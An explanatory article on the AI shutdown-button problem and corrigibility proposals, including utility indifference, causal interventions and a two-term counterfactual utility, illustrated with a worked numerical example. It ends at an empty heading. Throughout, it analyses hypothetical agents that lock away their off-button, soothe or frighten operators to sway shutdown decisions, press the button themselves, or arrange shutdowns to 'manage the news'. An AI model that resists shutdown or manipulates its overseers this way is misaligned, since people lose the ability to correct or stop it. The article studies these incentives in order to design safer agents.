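# Counterfactual utility terms in corrigibility proposals: how conditioning on whether humans press a button changes an agent's incentives

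## The shutdown button problem

The shutdown problem in AI safety is how to design a capable artificial agent that people can switch off with a button and that does nothing to influence whether they press it. A simple program has no means of interfering, but an agent that understands its situation well enough could disable the button, talk its operators out of using it, or build a second agent that has no button. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) gave the problem its standard form in *Corrigibility*. They call an agent corrigible if it accepts correction or shutdown by its operators without resisting or manipulating them, and they study the button as a small, precisely defined case of corrigibility.

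Counterfactual utility terms are one family of proposed solutions. They score the agent both on what would happen if people tried to press the button and on what would happen if they did not, regardless of what people actually do. Researchers proposed them because simpler scores fail. The two simplest are one that ignores the button and one that rewards the agent for shutting down.

### Expected utility, policies and incentives

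A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent that is unsure what an action will lead to can multiply the utility of each outcome by its own estimate of that outcome's probability, then add up the results. The sum is the action's expected utility, and an expected-utility maximiser takes the action with the largest sum.

The forum post *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* explains the consequences with a casino example. A gambler with an even chance of winning $100 or $10 expects $55. If the casino cuts the large prize to $90 but raises its probability to three in four, the expected winnings rise to $70, so the gambler should accept the change. Giving up part of a good outcome is often worthwhile if it makes that outcome more likely. If "keep running" replaces the large prize and "shut down" replaces the small one,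 the same arithmetic gives an agent a reason to spend some effort keeping people away from its button.

In the model of Soares and colleagues the agent takes a first action, observes whether people have pressed the button, and then takes a final action. A policy is a complete rule for what the agent does after each possible observation, including what it does at the start, when it has observed nothing. Since the agent can predict its own final action A₂, it values a first action a at

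E[U; a] = Σₒ p(o; a) · U(a, o, A₂(a, o)),

where o runs over the possible observations and p(o; a) is the probability of observing o after a. The first action affects the sum in two ways. It changes how well things go given each observation, and it changes which observation is likely. The trouble with the button comes in through the probabilities.

An agent has an incentive to control the button when it can raise its expected utility by changing whether it is pressed. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) formalizes this idea and limits it to what the agent can feasibly bring about, because an earlier definition also counted events beyond the agent's reach. Such an incentive depends on which actions score best, so an agent can have one without fearing death or disliking its operators.

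Most goals give an agent an incentive to stay on. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, starts from Stuart Russell's phrase for this, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine whose only aim is to fetch coffee fails if someone turns it off halfway. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this reasoning generalises too quickly from a single goal to everything an agent cares about. An agent might also value human preferences, and that could outweigh whatever it gains by surviving. The objection is fair, but it relies on the agent having the right goals in roughly the right proportions, and people want a shutdown button mainly for the case where it does not.

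### What a solution must satisfy

Soares and colleagues list five conditions on the utility function U of an agent with a shutdown button:

1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent the press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or to cause the press in some other way.
4. U gives it an incentive to build subagents and successor agents only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.
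5. Otherwise, the agent maximises the utility function that its programmers wrote for its ordinary work.

The function in the last condition, here called V, is only a first attempt at stating what the programmers want. It may be wrong in ways they have not noticed.

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) reduces the list to three requirements: the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, it does not try to prevent or cause the press, and it otherwise pursues its goals competently. This version leaves out successor agents. It also leaves out repairing a broken button, which Soares and colleagues count as part of corrigibility. Arbital's *Utility indifference* keeps a related requirement, that the agent should want to preserve the switch even when it can modify itself. Without the competence requirement, the problem would be trivial, since an agent that never does anything would meet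 the other two. Thornley also notes that if safe agents are useless, developers may choose to build useful ones that nobody can shut down.

The requirement that the agent not cause the button to be pressed is the least obvious one, and Thorstad drops it. He sees no reason to assume that an agent whose actions are leading to a catastrophe should not encourage people to stop it. Soares and colleagues are concerned with a different case, in which an agent that gains from a press but cannot reach the button might deliberately cause harm until its programmers press it.

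Thornley proves three theorems about how hard these requirements are to satisfy together. The First Theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent the press or try to cause it, where its choice changes only the probability of a press. Under six fairly mild conditions, including that the agent thinks at least a step ahead and does not mind having meddled with the button as such, it will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers the button unpressed and to cause the press if it prefers the button pressed. An agent with no preference either way would avoid this result, but the Second Theorem limits how often an agent can lack a preference. It assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive, do not depend on which other options are available, and are complete, meaning that the agent either prefers one of any two prospects or is exactly indifferent between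 them. Any improvement to one of two equal prospects then creates a preference. For example, suppose a fact-finding agent can discover between zero and five facts in either a short life or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer within each. Of the 36 pairings of a short life with a long one, it can lack a preference in at most six. The Third Theorem shows that an agent patient enough to wait for a larger gain will sometimes give up earlier gains to prevent or cause a later press, and that it will give up more the more patient it is. In one example, the agent forgoes 50 facts at the first step so that it can still be running at the second and discover 101.

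Thorstad replies that the First Theorem ignores the information in a shutdown request. People who ask a machine to stop usually have a reason, so a machine that treats the request as evidence may conclude that continuing risks disaster and, given its own goals, prefer to stop. It may also care whether it resists or respects a request already made, which would violate Thornley's condition that the agent does not mind meddling with the button. Both replies depend on an agent whose utility function responds properly to what people want. Soares and colleagues had considered an agent that is uncertain about its goals and learns them from humans, and they thought it would still resist correction of mistakes in the learning rule. Their example is an agent built to maximise people's internal satisfaction. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would be expected to resist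 anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. Thorstad is right that the theorems do not show how often real systems would go that badly wrong.

### A running example

Suppose an agent chooses one of five actions: work openly, reassure people, alarm people, lock the button away, or press the button itself. After that, it has no more choices. It shuts down if someone presses the button, and otherwise it keeps running.

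V is 0 if the agent shuts down. If it keeps running, V is 0.80 after open work and 0.78 after either reassurance or alarm, which take a little effort away from the work. Locking the button away takes more effort, so V is then 0.75. The agent's world model also contains a variable for whether people want to stop it, and so try to press the button. The probability that they do is 0.2 after open work, 0.05 after reassurance and 0.9 after alarm. People who try to press the button succeed unless the agent has locked it away.

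Reassurance here means soothing talk that doesn't change how safe the agent is. An agent could also make humans less likely to press the button by becoming more trustworthy, and Soares and colleagues point out that their formal description of manipulation does not distinguish this from reassurance.

| First action | V if it keeps running | Chance of shutdown | Expected score with V alone | Expected score with 1 for shutdown |
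|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work openly | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.640 | 0.840 |
| Reassure people | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.741 | 0.791 |
| Alarm people | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.078 | 0.978 |
| Lock the button away | 0.75 | 0 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Press the button itself | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An agent that maximises only V locks the button away. Doing so yields 0.75, which is 0.05 less than open work would yield if nobody interfered, but it removes the risk of interference. Open work has a one-in-five chance of ending with nothing, so its expected value is 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.64. Reassurance comes very close to the lock, at 0.95 × 0.78 = 0.741.

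If designers try to fix this with a penalty of 0.15 for touching the lock, the lock scores 0.60 and the agent reassures people instead. The same penalty for reassurance would cut its score to 0.591 and bring open work to the top of this list, but a real agent has more than five options. Soares and colleagues argue that penalties of this kind lead the agent to look for ways to influence people that the penalties don't cover. Thornley similarly worries that an agent trained to dislike meddling with its button might learn to avoid only the methods that came up in training. In both cases the agent still gains from keeping the button unpressed, so the designers have to anticipate every method it could use.

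### Paying for shutdown

A more direct approach changes the utility of shutting down. The plain switch gives the agent utility V if nobody presses the button, and a fixed utility c if someone presses it and the agent shuts down. If c = 1, this fixed utility is more than the agent can get by running.

The agent now presses the button itself, which guarantees a score of 1. Alarming people comes second, at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.78 = 0.978. Open work scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.84, and the lock is now last. The payment has reversed the ranking of the five options, so open work, the only one that leaves the decision to people, remains third.

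Some researchers think an agent like this could be useful. Goldstein and Robinson (2024) argue in *Shutdown-seeking AI* that an AI with access to its own off-button would simply press it, and that the danger of its manipulating people into shutting it down is not so serious. Conitzer would make the button hard to reach, so that the agent does useful work until it becomes capable enough to reach the button and switch itself off. With these numbers, pressing the button scores higher than alarming people, which supports Goldstein and Robinson's first claim. But an agent that can always reach its button does no work. If it can't reach the button, alarming people becomes its best action, well ahead of open work, so Conitzer's arrangement requires that any ability to frighten people also give the agent a quicker way to the button. He accepts that this may be hard to get right, and he lists other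 ways the plan could fail, such as the agent creating further AI systems to make sure that its shutdown has worked.

Setting c, the agent's utility if the button is pressed, below 1 works better. With c below 0.18 the agent still locks the button away, and between 0.18 and about 0.673 it reassures people. Between about 0.673 and 0.80 it works openly, and above 0.80 it presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove in two theorems that the agent generally has reason to spend effort on preventing the press if c is too low and on causing it if c is too high. Their formula for the lower limit takes the V that reassurance yields and subtracts a term for the V that reassurance gives up. Here reassurance lowers V by 0.02 and the chance of a press by 0.15, so the limit is 0.78 − (0.8 × 0.02)/0.15, or about 0.673.

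The balanced compensation they suggest equals the most V the agent could get with the button unpressed, which is 0.80 in the example. At exactly 0.80, open work ties with pressing the button, so a designer would aim slightly lower. How much lower depends on how much utility the agent loses by manipulating people. If the agent lost no utility by reassuring them, the lower limit would also rise to 0.80, leaving no range of safe values.

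Even a well-chosen reward for shutting down can stop working when the agent's expectations change. Suppose the programmers set c at 0.75, and the agent then learns, before it acts, that every way of running is worth half of what it had thought. Open work drops to 0.47, so the agent prefers to press the button, which still yields 0.75. If it learns instead that running is worth a quarter more, reassurance at 0.964 overtakes open work at 0.95. Soares and colleagues make the same point with an agent that starts out indifferent to its button and then wins the lottery. They then let the reward vary with the agent's expectations, to compensate for whatever it loses by shutting down.

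## Conditioning on a press and setting it by intervention

Utility indifference means adjusting an agent's utility function so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not people press its button. Armstrong proposed the idea in *Utility indifference* (2010) and presented a later version in *Motivated Value Selection* (2015). Soares and colleagues adapted the later version to the shutdown button, which resulted in their varying reward for shutting down.

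### How the compensation works

Let B be a variable worth 1 if someone presses the button and the agent shuts down, and 0 otherwise. It stands in here for the more general shutdown utility function that Soares and colleagues allow. Their agent maximises

U(a, o, a₂) = V(a, o, a₂) if nobody presses the button,

U(a, o, a₂) = B(a, o, a₂) + f(a) if someone does,

where a, o and a₂ are the first action, the observation and the final action, as before. The compensation f(a) is

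f(a) = E[V | no press; a] − E[B | press; a].

E[V | no press; a] is the average V the agent expects after a in cases where nobody presses the button, and E[B | press; a] is the average B it expects in cases where someone does. Adding the expected V makes up for what the agent would have achieved by running, which removes its reason to prevent a press. Subtracting the expected B cancels whatever it would gain from the shutdown itself, which removes its reason to cause a press. Since f(a) does not depend on the final action, it doesn't affect what the agent does after a press. The agent then chooses its action based only on B, so it shuts down.

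To see why the agent gains nothing by changing the chance of a press, write v(a) for E[V | no press; a] and p for the probability of a press after a. If nobody presses the button, the agent expects v(a). If someone does, it expects E[B | press; a] + v(a) − E[B | press; a], which is also v(a). Its overall expectation is therefore

(1 − p) · v(a) + p · v(a) = v(a),

and p has dropped out. The agent will not give up any V, however little, to make a press more or less likely. Until it sees whether anyone has pressed the button, it acts exactly like a V-maximiser that is certain nobody will.

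In the running example, open work now scores 0.80, reassurance and alarm score 0.78, and locking the button away scores 0.75, so open work beats every way of influencing people. It also stays ahead in two situations where the agent's expectations change and the fixed reward of 0.75 failed. If every way of running turns out to be worth half as much, open work scores 0.40 and reassurance 0.39. If running is worth a quarter more, they score 1.00 and 0.975.

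The compensation has to cover everything the agent could get by avoiding shutdown. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a system that receives compensation only once it reaches a state where people can switch it off. The system goes there, and people keep control, if avoiding that state would leave it slightly worse off. It stays away if doing so brings a small benefit, for instance because it can reuse the button's parts. Carey also considers compensating the system for everything it could have had by avoiding shutdown. The system is then exactly indifferent, and nothing determines what it does. Letting people break the ties would make it defer to them whenever its actions affect the chance of shutdown, which defeats the purpose of giving it autonomy. The formula of Soares and colleagues avoids the tie after a press, since only B counts there, but it can still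 produce ties beforehand. If reassuring people didn't reduce V, it would score the same as working openly. The agent also wouldn't give up any V to make its successors obey the button.

If the action is pressing the button itself and the press is certain, there are no unpressed cases to average over, so computing v(a) means dividing zero by zero. Armstrong's original version avoids this problem.

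### Armstrong's random event

Armstrong's 2010 report begins with a person who keeps a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. An AI that wants to survive has reason to take control of the explosives or the person. Armstrong makes the explosion depend on a random event X, such as a quantum measurement. X almost always equals 1, which sets off the explosives, but it occasionally equals 0, which leaves the AI unharmed. He then changes the AI's utility u in every possible world ω where X = 1 to

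v(ω) = u(ω) − U(E₁) + U(E₀).

E₁ and E₀ are the sets of worlds that share ω's history up to X, with X equal to 1 in E₁ and 0 in E₀. U(E₁) and U(E₀) are the expected utilities within each set. After the change, the AI values being blown up as much as the explosives failing, and its designers can make the change without understanding what u contains. A quantum measurement is suitable because its probability stays constant and neither outcome becomes impossible, so the calculation never divides by zero.

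In the forum discussion of *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, a reader pointed out that designers could get the same behaviour by giving the AI a prior belief that X cannot equal 1. Armstrong agreed but preferred to change the utility, because an AI with the false belief might work out that people had tampered with it, and if X did equal 1, it would have witnessed something it considered impossible. The reader also doubted that the method would make much difference, because an AI that disregards the explosives would still avoid alarming the observer, who might have other ways to stop it. Armstrong replied that the AI might at least neutralise those other countermeasures first, which would give people time.

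In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) state when this equivalence holds. They call an event unriggable if its probability, given what has happened so far, is the same under every policy the agent could follow. If an agent receives a constant reward whenever an unriggable event happens, it behaves as though the event were impossible. This makes the agent indifferent to the event, but Soares and colleagues note that Armstrong's version also leads the agent to take bad gambles, because it acts as if it had incorrect beliefs. For instance, it might bet everything it owns that the detonator will fail.

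People's decision to press the button is riggable because it depends on what the agent does. The compensation formula conditions on that decision, which gives the agent a new way to exploit the button.

### Managing the news

Suppose luck affects how well open work goes, and good and bad luck are equally likely. V is 1.0 with good luck and 0.6 with bad luck, so the average is still 0.80. People press the button with probability 0.2 whatever the luck. The agent can also build a small arm that presses the button if luck is bad, which lowers V by 0.02.

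Once the arm is in place, the button stays unpressed only if luck is good and people leave it alone. V is then always 0.98, so E[V | no press; a] is 0.98. Without the arm, good and bad luck are equally common among the unpressed cases, and the average V is 0.80. The indifferent agent ranks its actions by E[V | no press; a], so it builds the arm. It would do so as long as building the arm lowered V by less than 0.20.

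The arm does not improve the agent's luck, which is still bad half the time, and the agent now shuts down whenever its luck is bad. The average V the agent actually obtains falls from 0.64 to 0.4 × 0.98 = 0.392. The agent accepts this because it is compensated for every shutdown as though the shutdown had interrupted a success, so a shutdown after bad luck gives it the same 0.98, on average, as a run with good luck.

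Soares and colleagues found the problem in their own proposal. In their example, a coin toss gives the agent 10 on heads and 0 on tails. Watching the coin has an expected value of 5, and building an arm that presses the button on tails has an expected value of 10. They compare this to evidential decision theory, under which an agent chooses the action that would be the best news to learn it had taken. The philosopher David Lewis criticised that theory for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news".

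The distortion grows as a good outcome becomes less likely. An agent that buys a lottery ticket and arranges to be shut down unless it wins will value the ticket as a certain win. A critic raised this objection to Armstrong's proposal in the discussion of *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, using a lottery that costs 1 with probability 99% and pays 99 with probability 1%. Playing is worth 0 on average. If the player commits to dying after a loss, playing appears to be worth 99, because the player survives only by winning. Armstrong answered that his correction compares only worlds with the same history up to X. If the ticket has lost before X happens, it has lost whether X equals 1 or 0, so the agent gets no credit for a win by dying. The critic accepted this. The answer works because the agent has no control over X, but an agent can often control whether someone presses its button.

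Soares and colleagues describe worse versions than an arm on a button. An agent that cannot reach its button could again cause harm so that people shut it down, but this time only after disappointments. The agent also has a reason to change people who tend to press the button after events that are very good news according to V. V may be wrong, so those events could be what alarmed them.

Fixing the weight on a press does not help either. Arbital discusses an agent that maximises V and a shutdown utility in constant proportions, for instance

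0.75 · E[V | no press; a] + 0.25 · E[B | press; a].

This agent has no reason to make a press more or less likely overall, since the weights never change, but it still has a reason to choose under what circumstances the press happens. The arm raises its score from 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 = 0.85 to 0.75 × 0.98 + 0.25 = 0.985. In Arbital's example, an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting Earth. The agent commits to pressing the button if the asteroid hits, and then behaves as though it had reduced the chance of an impact to 25%.

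### Causal models and intervention

A causal model is a list of variables, each with a rule that gives its value, or the probabilities of its possible values, from its direct causes. In the example, luck has no causes within the model. Whether the button is pressed depends on people and, once the agent has built the arm, also on luck. V depends on luck, the cost of the arm and whether the agent keeps running.

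Conditioning on X = x means restricting attention to the cases in which X has the value x and rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1. This uses the value of X as evidence about its causes. An intervention, written do(X = x) in Judea Pearl's notation, sets X to x and deletes the rule that would normally determine it. All the other rules stay the same, so the intervention can change X's effects but not its causes. For example, a silent smoke alarm is evidence that the kitchen is not on fire, but silencing the alarm by removing its battery has no effect on whether there is a fire.

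With the arm in place, the button goes unpressed with probability 0.4, and only when luck is good. Conditioning on no press therefore raises the probability of good luck from 0.5 to 0.4/0.4 = 1. Setting the press to "no" by intervention disconnects the arm and leaves the probability of good luck at 0.5, so the agent expects 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.58 = 0.78.

| | Without the arm | With the arm |
|---|---|---|
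| V, conditioning on no press | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| V, with the press set to "no" by intervention | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| V the agent actually obtains, on average | 0.64 | 0.392 |

The two methods agree without the arm because a press then gives no information about luck. They differ once the agent makes the press depend on something else it cares about. Under intervention, the arm lowers the agent's utility by 0.02 and has no benefit, so the agent doesn't build it.

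The compensation formula treats the agent's own action and the press differently. The agent evaluates an action by asking what would happen if it took that action, which is close to an intervention. But it treats the press as an observation, even if its own action determines when the press happens.

### Repairing the compensation

Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might solve the problem but left the details to future work. Readers soon proposed some online. One proposal makes the compensation depend on what the agent has observed. After a press, the agent receives the V it could have obtained by continuing from that observation, which is 0.58 after bad luck and 0.98 after good luck. The arm then scores 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.58 = 0.78, the same as under intervention and less than the 0.80 for open work.

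Another proposal from the same discussion uses interventions explicitly:

U = V + E[B | do(press); a] if nobody presses the button,

U = B + E[V | do(no press); a] if someone does.

This also gives the agent a stake in how well it would shut down if someone pressed the button, even when nobody does. Supporters of this approach thought it met all five conditions for a solution but expected to find hidden faults.

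Intervention can still leave the agent with an incentive to build the arm if it calculates the expected V under do(no press) from what it knew before it learned its luck. A press after bad luck then gives it 0.78, the average over good and bad luck, instead of the 0.58 it would have got by carrying on. Unpressed cases still give it 0.98. B adds 1 in every case, so it doesn't affect the comparison. V and its replacement add 0.4 × 0.98 + 0.6 × 0.78 = 0.86 with the arm and 0.80 without it, so the agent still builds the arm. Intervention removes the incentive only if the agent also takes into account what it has learned about its luck, or if it evaluates V under do(no press) in every case, including those where nobody presses the button.

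Armstrong and O'Rourke base their compensation on the agent's actual history. They consider an agent that should pursue one reward until a certain time and a different reward afterwards. At the changeover, the agent receives the most it could still have expected under the old reward, minus what it expects to obtain under the new one. Both expectations depend on everything it has observed so far, so bad luck it has already observed lowers the compensation. They warn that the agent would lose nothing by deleting the compensation from its own program. To make it more stable, they suggest subtracting slightly less than the full expected value of the new reward.

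Armstrong and O'Rourke also use a counterfactual to separate a reward from an event that the agent can influence. In their example, a robot at a concert gives wristbands to adults at the door and later works at the bar, where it earns a reward for serving people who have wristbands. The robot loses reward if it asks for ID, and people check its decisions only 1% of the time. Its expected reward per guest is about 0.50 if it gives wristbands to those who look old enough and 0.99 if it gives them to everyone. The remedy is to reward the robot for serving guests who would have had a wristband if it had always checked ID. The robot can't change who those guests are by handing out more wristbands, but the actual wristbands also no longer affect its reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that this makes the method unsuitable when people want to direct the agent through the event itself. This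 limitation applies to a shutdown button, because the agent has to respond when someone really presses it.

### Ignoring effects through one channel

Jessica Taylor and Chris Olah generalised the idea beyond shutdown. They wanted an agent to maximise a quantity while ignoring any effect its action has on that quantity through one variable, the channel. The channel could be a button or the program that calculates the agent's reward. In the second case, the agent would have no reason to rewrite the program.

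Their method separates two roles that an action normally plays. Call the channel X, and let d be a probability distribution over actions that describes how the agent behaves. The agent first works out how likely each value of X is when it behaves according to d. It then compares alternative distributions d′ by their score

v_d(d′) = E[U | do(A = a′), do(X = x)],

where it draws a′ from d′ and draws x separately, from the values that X takes when the agent follows d. A distribution d is acceptable if no alternative scores higher than d itself. The agent's real behaviour thus determines the chance of a press, but that chance stays the same while the agent considers alternatives.

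In the running example with a utility of 1 for shutdown, if the agent plans to work openly, the chance of a press is 0.2 and open work scores 0.84, as it did under the plain switch. Reassurance and alarm now score 0.824 and the lock scores 0.80, so open work is acceptable. If the agent plans to use the lock instead, the chance of a press is 0. Open work then scores 0.80 and the lock 0.75, so the lock fails the test. Alarming people also fails. Unfortunately, the agent pressing the button itself passes, because the chance of a press is then 1, every action scores 1, and the agent has no reason to switch to a different one.

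Sometimes no single action is acceptable and the agent has to randomise. Suppose people press the button exactly when the agent expands its operations. Expanding is worth 1 if nobody presses and 0 if they do, while staying idle is worth 0 if nobody presses and 1 if they do. Whichever action the agent plans to take, the other one looks better. The only acceptable plan is to choose each with probability one half. That plan scores 0.5, but the agent always receives 0, because people press whenever it expands and never when it stays idle.

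According to Arbital, the method needs an intervention on X because an agent that conditioned on a press would again try to make the press coincide with the asteroid. The chance of a press would then change, which would change the best plan, and the agent might never settle on one. Under do(X = x), the agent gains nothing by linking the press to the asteroid. Arbital also describes a suspected problem with the intervention: the agent ignores real correlations between the button and the rest of the world and may treat the actual situation as nearly impossible.

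An agent that treats the press as independent of what it has observed can choose a worse plan. Suppose the agent sees a fair coin land and then makes either a paperclip or a staple. People press the button if the coin lands heads and leave it alone if it lands tails. A paperclip is worth 1 if they press, a staple is worth 0.8 if they don't, and anything else is worth 0. The best plan is to make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails, which yields 0.9 on average. But the agent treats the press as a separate draw with probability one half, unrelated to the coin, so it always makes paperclips and averages only 0.5. One could defend this behavior as what the designers asked for, since the coin matters only through the button. But it is a drawback if people want an agent that notices signs of an approaching shutdown and prepares for it.

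Armstrong's variant, in *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, drops the requirement that the agent's plan and the chance of a press match. It calculates that chance from a fixed reference distribution over actions, which the agent does not optimise. This avoids the search for an acceptable distribution, but a commenter objected that the reference may have little to do with the agent's real behaviour. If people would never stop an agent that acted at random, an agent whose reference is random actions will be sure that nobody will press the button, and it won't check. Updating the chance on the agent's past actions would help. The same discussion raised the concern that such an agent might modify itself to keep its current estimate permanently.

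A comment three years later identified a more basic problem, which is that the variant fixes the probability of a press but the agent still conditions on the press when estimating how well things will go. With that probability fixed at 0.2, the arm scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.984 and open work scores 0.84, so the agent builds the arm and again manages the news. If the agent sets the press by intervention, the arm scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.78 = 0.824 and the agent does not build it.

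## A utility function with two counterfactual terms

Intervening on the button stops an agent from gaining by arranging when it is pressed. But people press the button because they want to stop the agent, and the pseudonymous forum writer tailcalled (2021), in *Stop button*, proposed intervening on that wish instead. The post responded to the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written that it is incredibly hard to give an agent a consistent utility function that lets people switch it off without also giving it a reason to manipulate them into doing so. tailcalled offered a utility function that might achieve this, and called it a good start rather than a full solution.

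### How the agent calculates the two terms

The utility function is

U = B_s + V_f.

V and B are the same as before, except that tailcalled adds a time limit to B, such as one minute for the shutdown. The subscript s means that the agent evaluates a quantity as if people wanted to stop it and so tried to press the button. The subscript f means that it evaluates the quantity as if nobody did. For a policy π, the expected score is

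U(π) = E[B | do(wish = yes), π] + E[V | do(wish = no), π].

To calculate this, the agent needs a causal model that it can run like a simulation, with a separate variable for whether people want to press the button. It runs the model twice for each policy:

1. It sets the wish to "yes", simulates what happens under the policy, and records whether the button is pressed and the agent shuts down. This gives B_s.
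2. It goes back to the same starting point, sets the wish to "no", simulates the policy again, and records V. This gives V_f.

If chance affects the results, the agent averages over many runs of each kind. Then it adds the two numbers.

The model resets the wish to the chosen value throughout each run, whatever the rest of the simulation implies. Setting it once at the start would not be enough. Suppose the model set the wish to "no" at the start of the V_f run and then let people react to the agent as usual. V_f would then equal the score of an agent that maximises V alone, which is 0.64 for open work and 0.741 for reassurance, so the agent would prefer to reassure people even if B_s were 1 in both cases.

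Both terms count in full regardless of what people actually want. If people do want to stop the agent, setting the wish to "yes" changes nothing, so B_s describes the actual situation, while V_f describes a world in which they have no such wish.

### Scores in the running example

| First action | B_s | V_f | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work openly | 1 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| Reassure people | 1 | 0.78 | 1.78 |
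| Alarm people | 1 | 0.78 | 1.78 |
| Press the button itself | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Lock the button away | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Open work ranks first because people who try to press the button succeed, and because the agent does its best work when nobody tries. Reassurance and alarm have opposite effects on people's actual wish to stop the agent, but they receive the same score because each affects it only by taking 0.02 of effort away from the work.

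The lock was the best choice for an agent that maximised V alone, but V_f applies to a world where nobody tries to press the button, so the lock can only lower V_f, by using up effort. It also reduces B_s to 0, because people who try to press the button fail. If the agent presses the button itself, B_s is 1, but it would have been 1 anyway, because people who want to press the button can do so without help. V_f drops to 0, because the agent has shut down in a world where nobody wanted it to.

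An agent that keeps running regardless of what people want can earn only V_f, and one that always shuts down can earn only B_s. To earn both, an agent must shut down when people want it to and keep running when they don't. In a follow-up post, *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility* (2021), tailcalled describes this as rewarding a causal connection between what people want and what happens, rather than rewarding the outcome.

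Utility indifference has no such reward. If the lock took no effort, an agent with the compensation formula would be indifferent between using it and working openly, since both would give it 0.80. With B_s in the sum, using the lock would lower the agent's total by a whole point, even if it took no effort.

That point offers less protection as the scale of V grows. Suppose something has a 10% chance of falling on the button while the agent works openly. V_f drops to 0.72 and open work scores 1.72, still far above the lock. If every value of V were a hundred times larger, open work would score 1 + 72 = 73 and the lock would score 75. The agent would then lock the button away to prevent accidents, even though this also keeps people from using it. tailcalled expects accidental presses to be much rarer than deliberate ones, which weakens this incentive but does not remove it. The designers therefore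 have to limit how large V can get relative to B.

### Why the agent gains nothing by manipulating people

The argument against manipulation has four premises:

1. The agent chooses the policy with the highest U.
2. U has no parts other than B_s and V_f.
3. The model fixes people's wish to stop the agent at "yes" when it calculates B_s and at "no" when it calculates V_f.
4. The agent's influence on that wish affects neither term in any other way.

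Two policies that differ only in how they affect people's wish to stop the agent therefore have the same score. The agent won't give up any V to make people more or less willing to press the button, whether by threats or by soothing talk. Because B_s already assumes that people want to stop the agent, it also gains nothing by torturing them into wanting this, as in one commenter's scenario where AIs torture the last humans so that they will always want their captors shut down.

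Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) formalize this reasoning in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They focus on what they call delicate parts of the environment, which deliberate action can easily harm and for which it is hard to specify a reward, such as the preferences of people who use a content recommendation system. They draw the causal model as a graph with arrows from causes to effects. An earlier theorem about such graphs implies that an agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if a path of arrows leads from its action to that variable and on to its utility. Fixing people's wish removes the arrows that lead into it, so no such path goes through the wish.

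Their own method sets the delicate variable to whatever value it would have had if the agent had taken some default action. This removes the incentive to manipulate people but would not be enough for a shutdown button. Suppose the agent maximises V alone, and the default action is open work. The chance that people want to stop it is then 0.2 whatever it does, so open work scores higher than reassurance, 0.64 to 0.624. But the lock still scores 0.75, because it prevents people from acting on their wish. tailcalled's sum removes this advantage by setting the wish to "no" in V_f, and B_s adds a reason to keep the button within reach.

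The third premise requires the wish to be a separate variable in the agent's model. Farquhar and colleagues similarly assume that the state of the world divides into delicate and robust parts. tailcalled suggests giving the agent one model of physics and another of how people behave, connected only through people's bodies. Designers could then replace the model of people with one in which people want to press the button. The people in the replacement would have to behave much as real people do, or the agent might allow them to press the button only if they did so in some unnatural way. A commenter added that the proposal is progress only if "the human wants to press the button" is easier to specify than other things that people want, which the commenter found plausible but not obvious. It does seem easier than specifying everything people value, since trying to press a button is a concrete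 action that a model can predict.

The fourth premise can fail because of V. People who trust the agent may give it more resources, and the counterfactual holds fixed only their wish to press the button, not their trust. If these resources raised V after reassurance from 0.78 to 0.83, reassurance would score 1.83 and beat open work. People who don't want to press the button might also cut the agent's power or funding, which would lower V_f and give the agent a reason to keep them calm. tailcalled acknowledges that V will probably give the agent reasons to hide that its goals differ from what people want. Adding another counterfactual, in which everyone trusts the agent whatever it does, might help, but tailcalled notes that trust is far more abstract than trying to press a button and may be much harder to define.

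A commenter pointed out that V could also undo the counterfactual directly if it places value on what happens in other possible worlds, for instance by counting torture as bad even in hypothetical ones. Maximising V_f might then involve trying to improve worlds in which people do want to stop the agent. tailcalled agreed that the results could be strange and assumed that V places no value on other possible worlds.

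### No motive to please people

An agent that gains nothing by changing people's wish to stop it also has no reason to avoid provoking that wish. The prospect that people would respond by pressing the button never counts against an action, so the threat of shutdown does not make the agent behave well. According to tailcalled, designers who want the agent to please people have to write that into V.

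For example, suppose the agent can work carelessly, which raises V to 0.82 while it runs but frightens people so much that they want to stop it with probability 0.9. Careless work scores 1.82 and beats open work. But the average V that the agent actually obtains falls from 0.64 to 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.082, because people usually shut it down. The button still works as intended, but people get very little work out of the agent. The agent also has little incentive to become more trustworthy. If being more careful reduced the chance of a shutdown from 0.2 to 0.05 but lowered V by 0.02, it would score 1.78, the same as reassurance.

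Manipulation can also happen as a side effect. If the most productive way of working also made people complacent, the agent would choose it for its productivity, and people would become less likely to press the button. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish an agent that has no incentive to influence something from one that tries not to influence it. They argue that removing the incentive is safe only if the delicate variable, the thing the agent should not manipulate, is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but stays shut when used as a mallet. They suggest that people's political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves while others try to influence them in many directions. Proving that a system is stable remains an open problem. For a shutdown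 button, people's judgement about when to press it would have to withstand an agent that ignores its effect on that judgement.

### Helping people press the button

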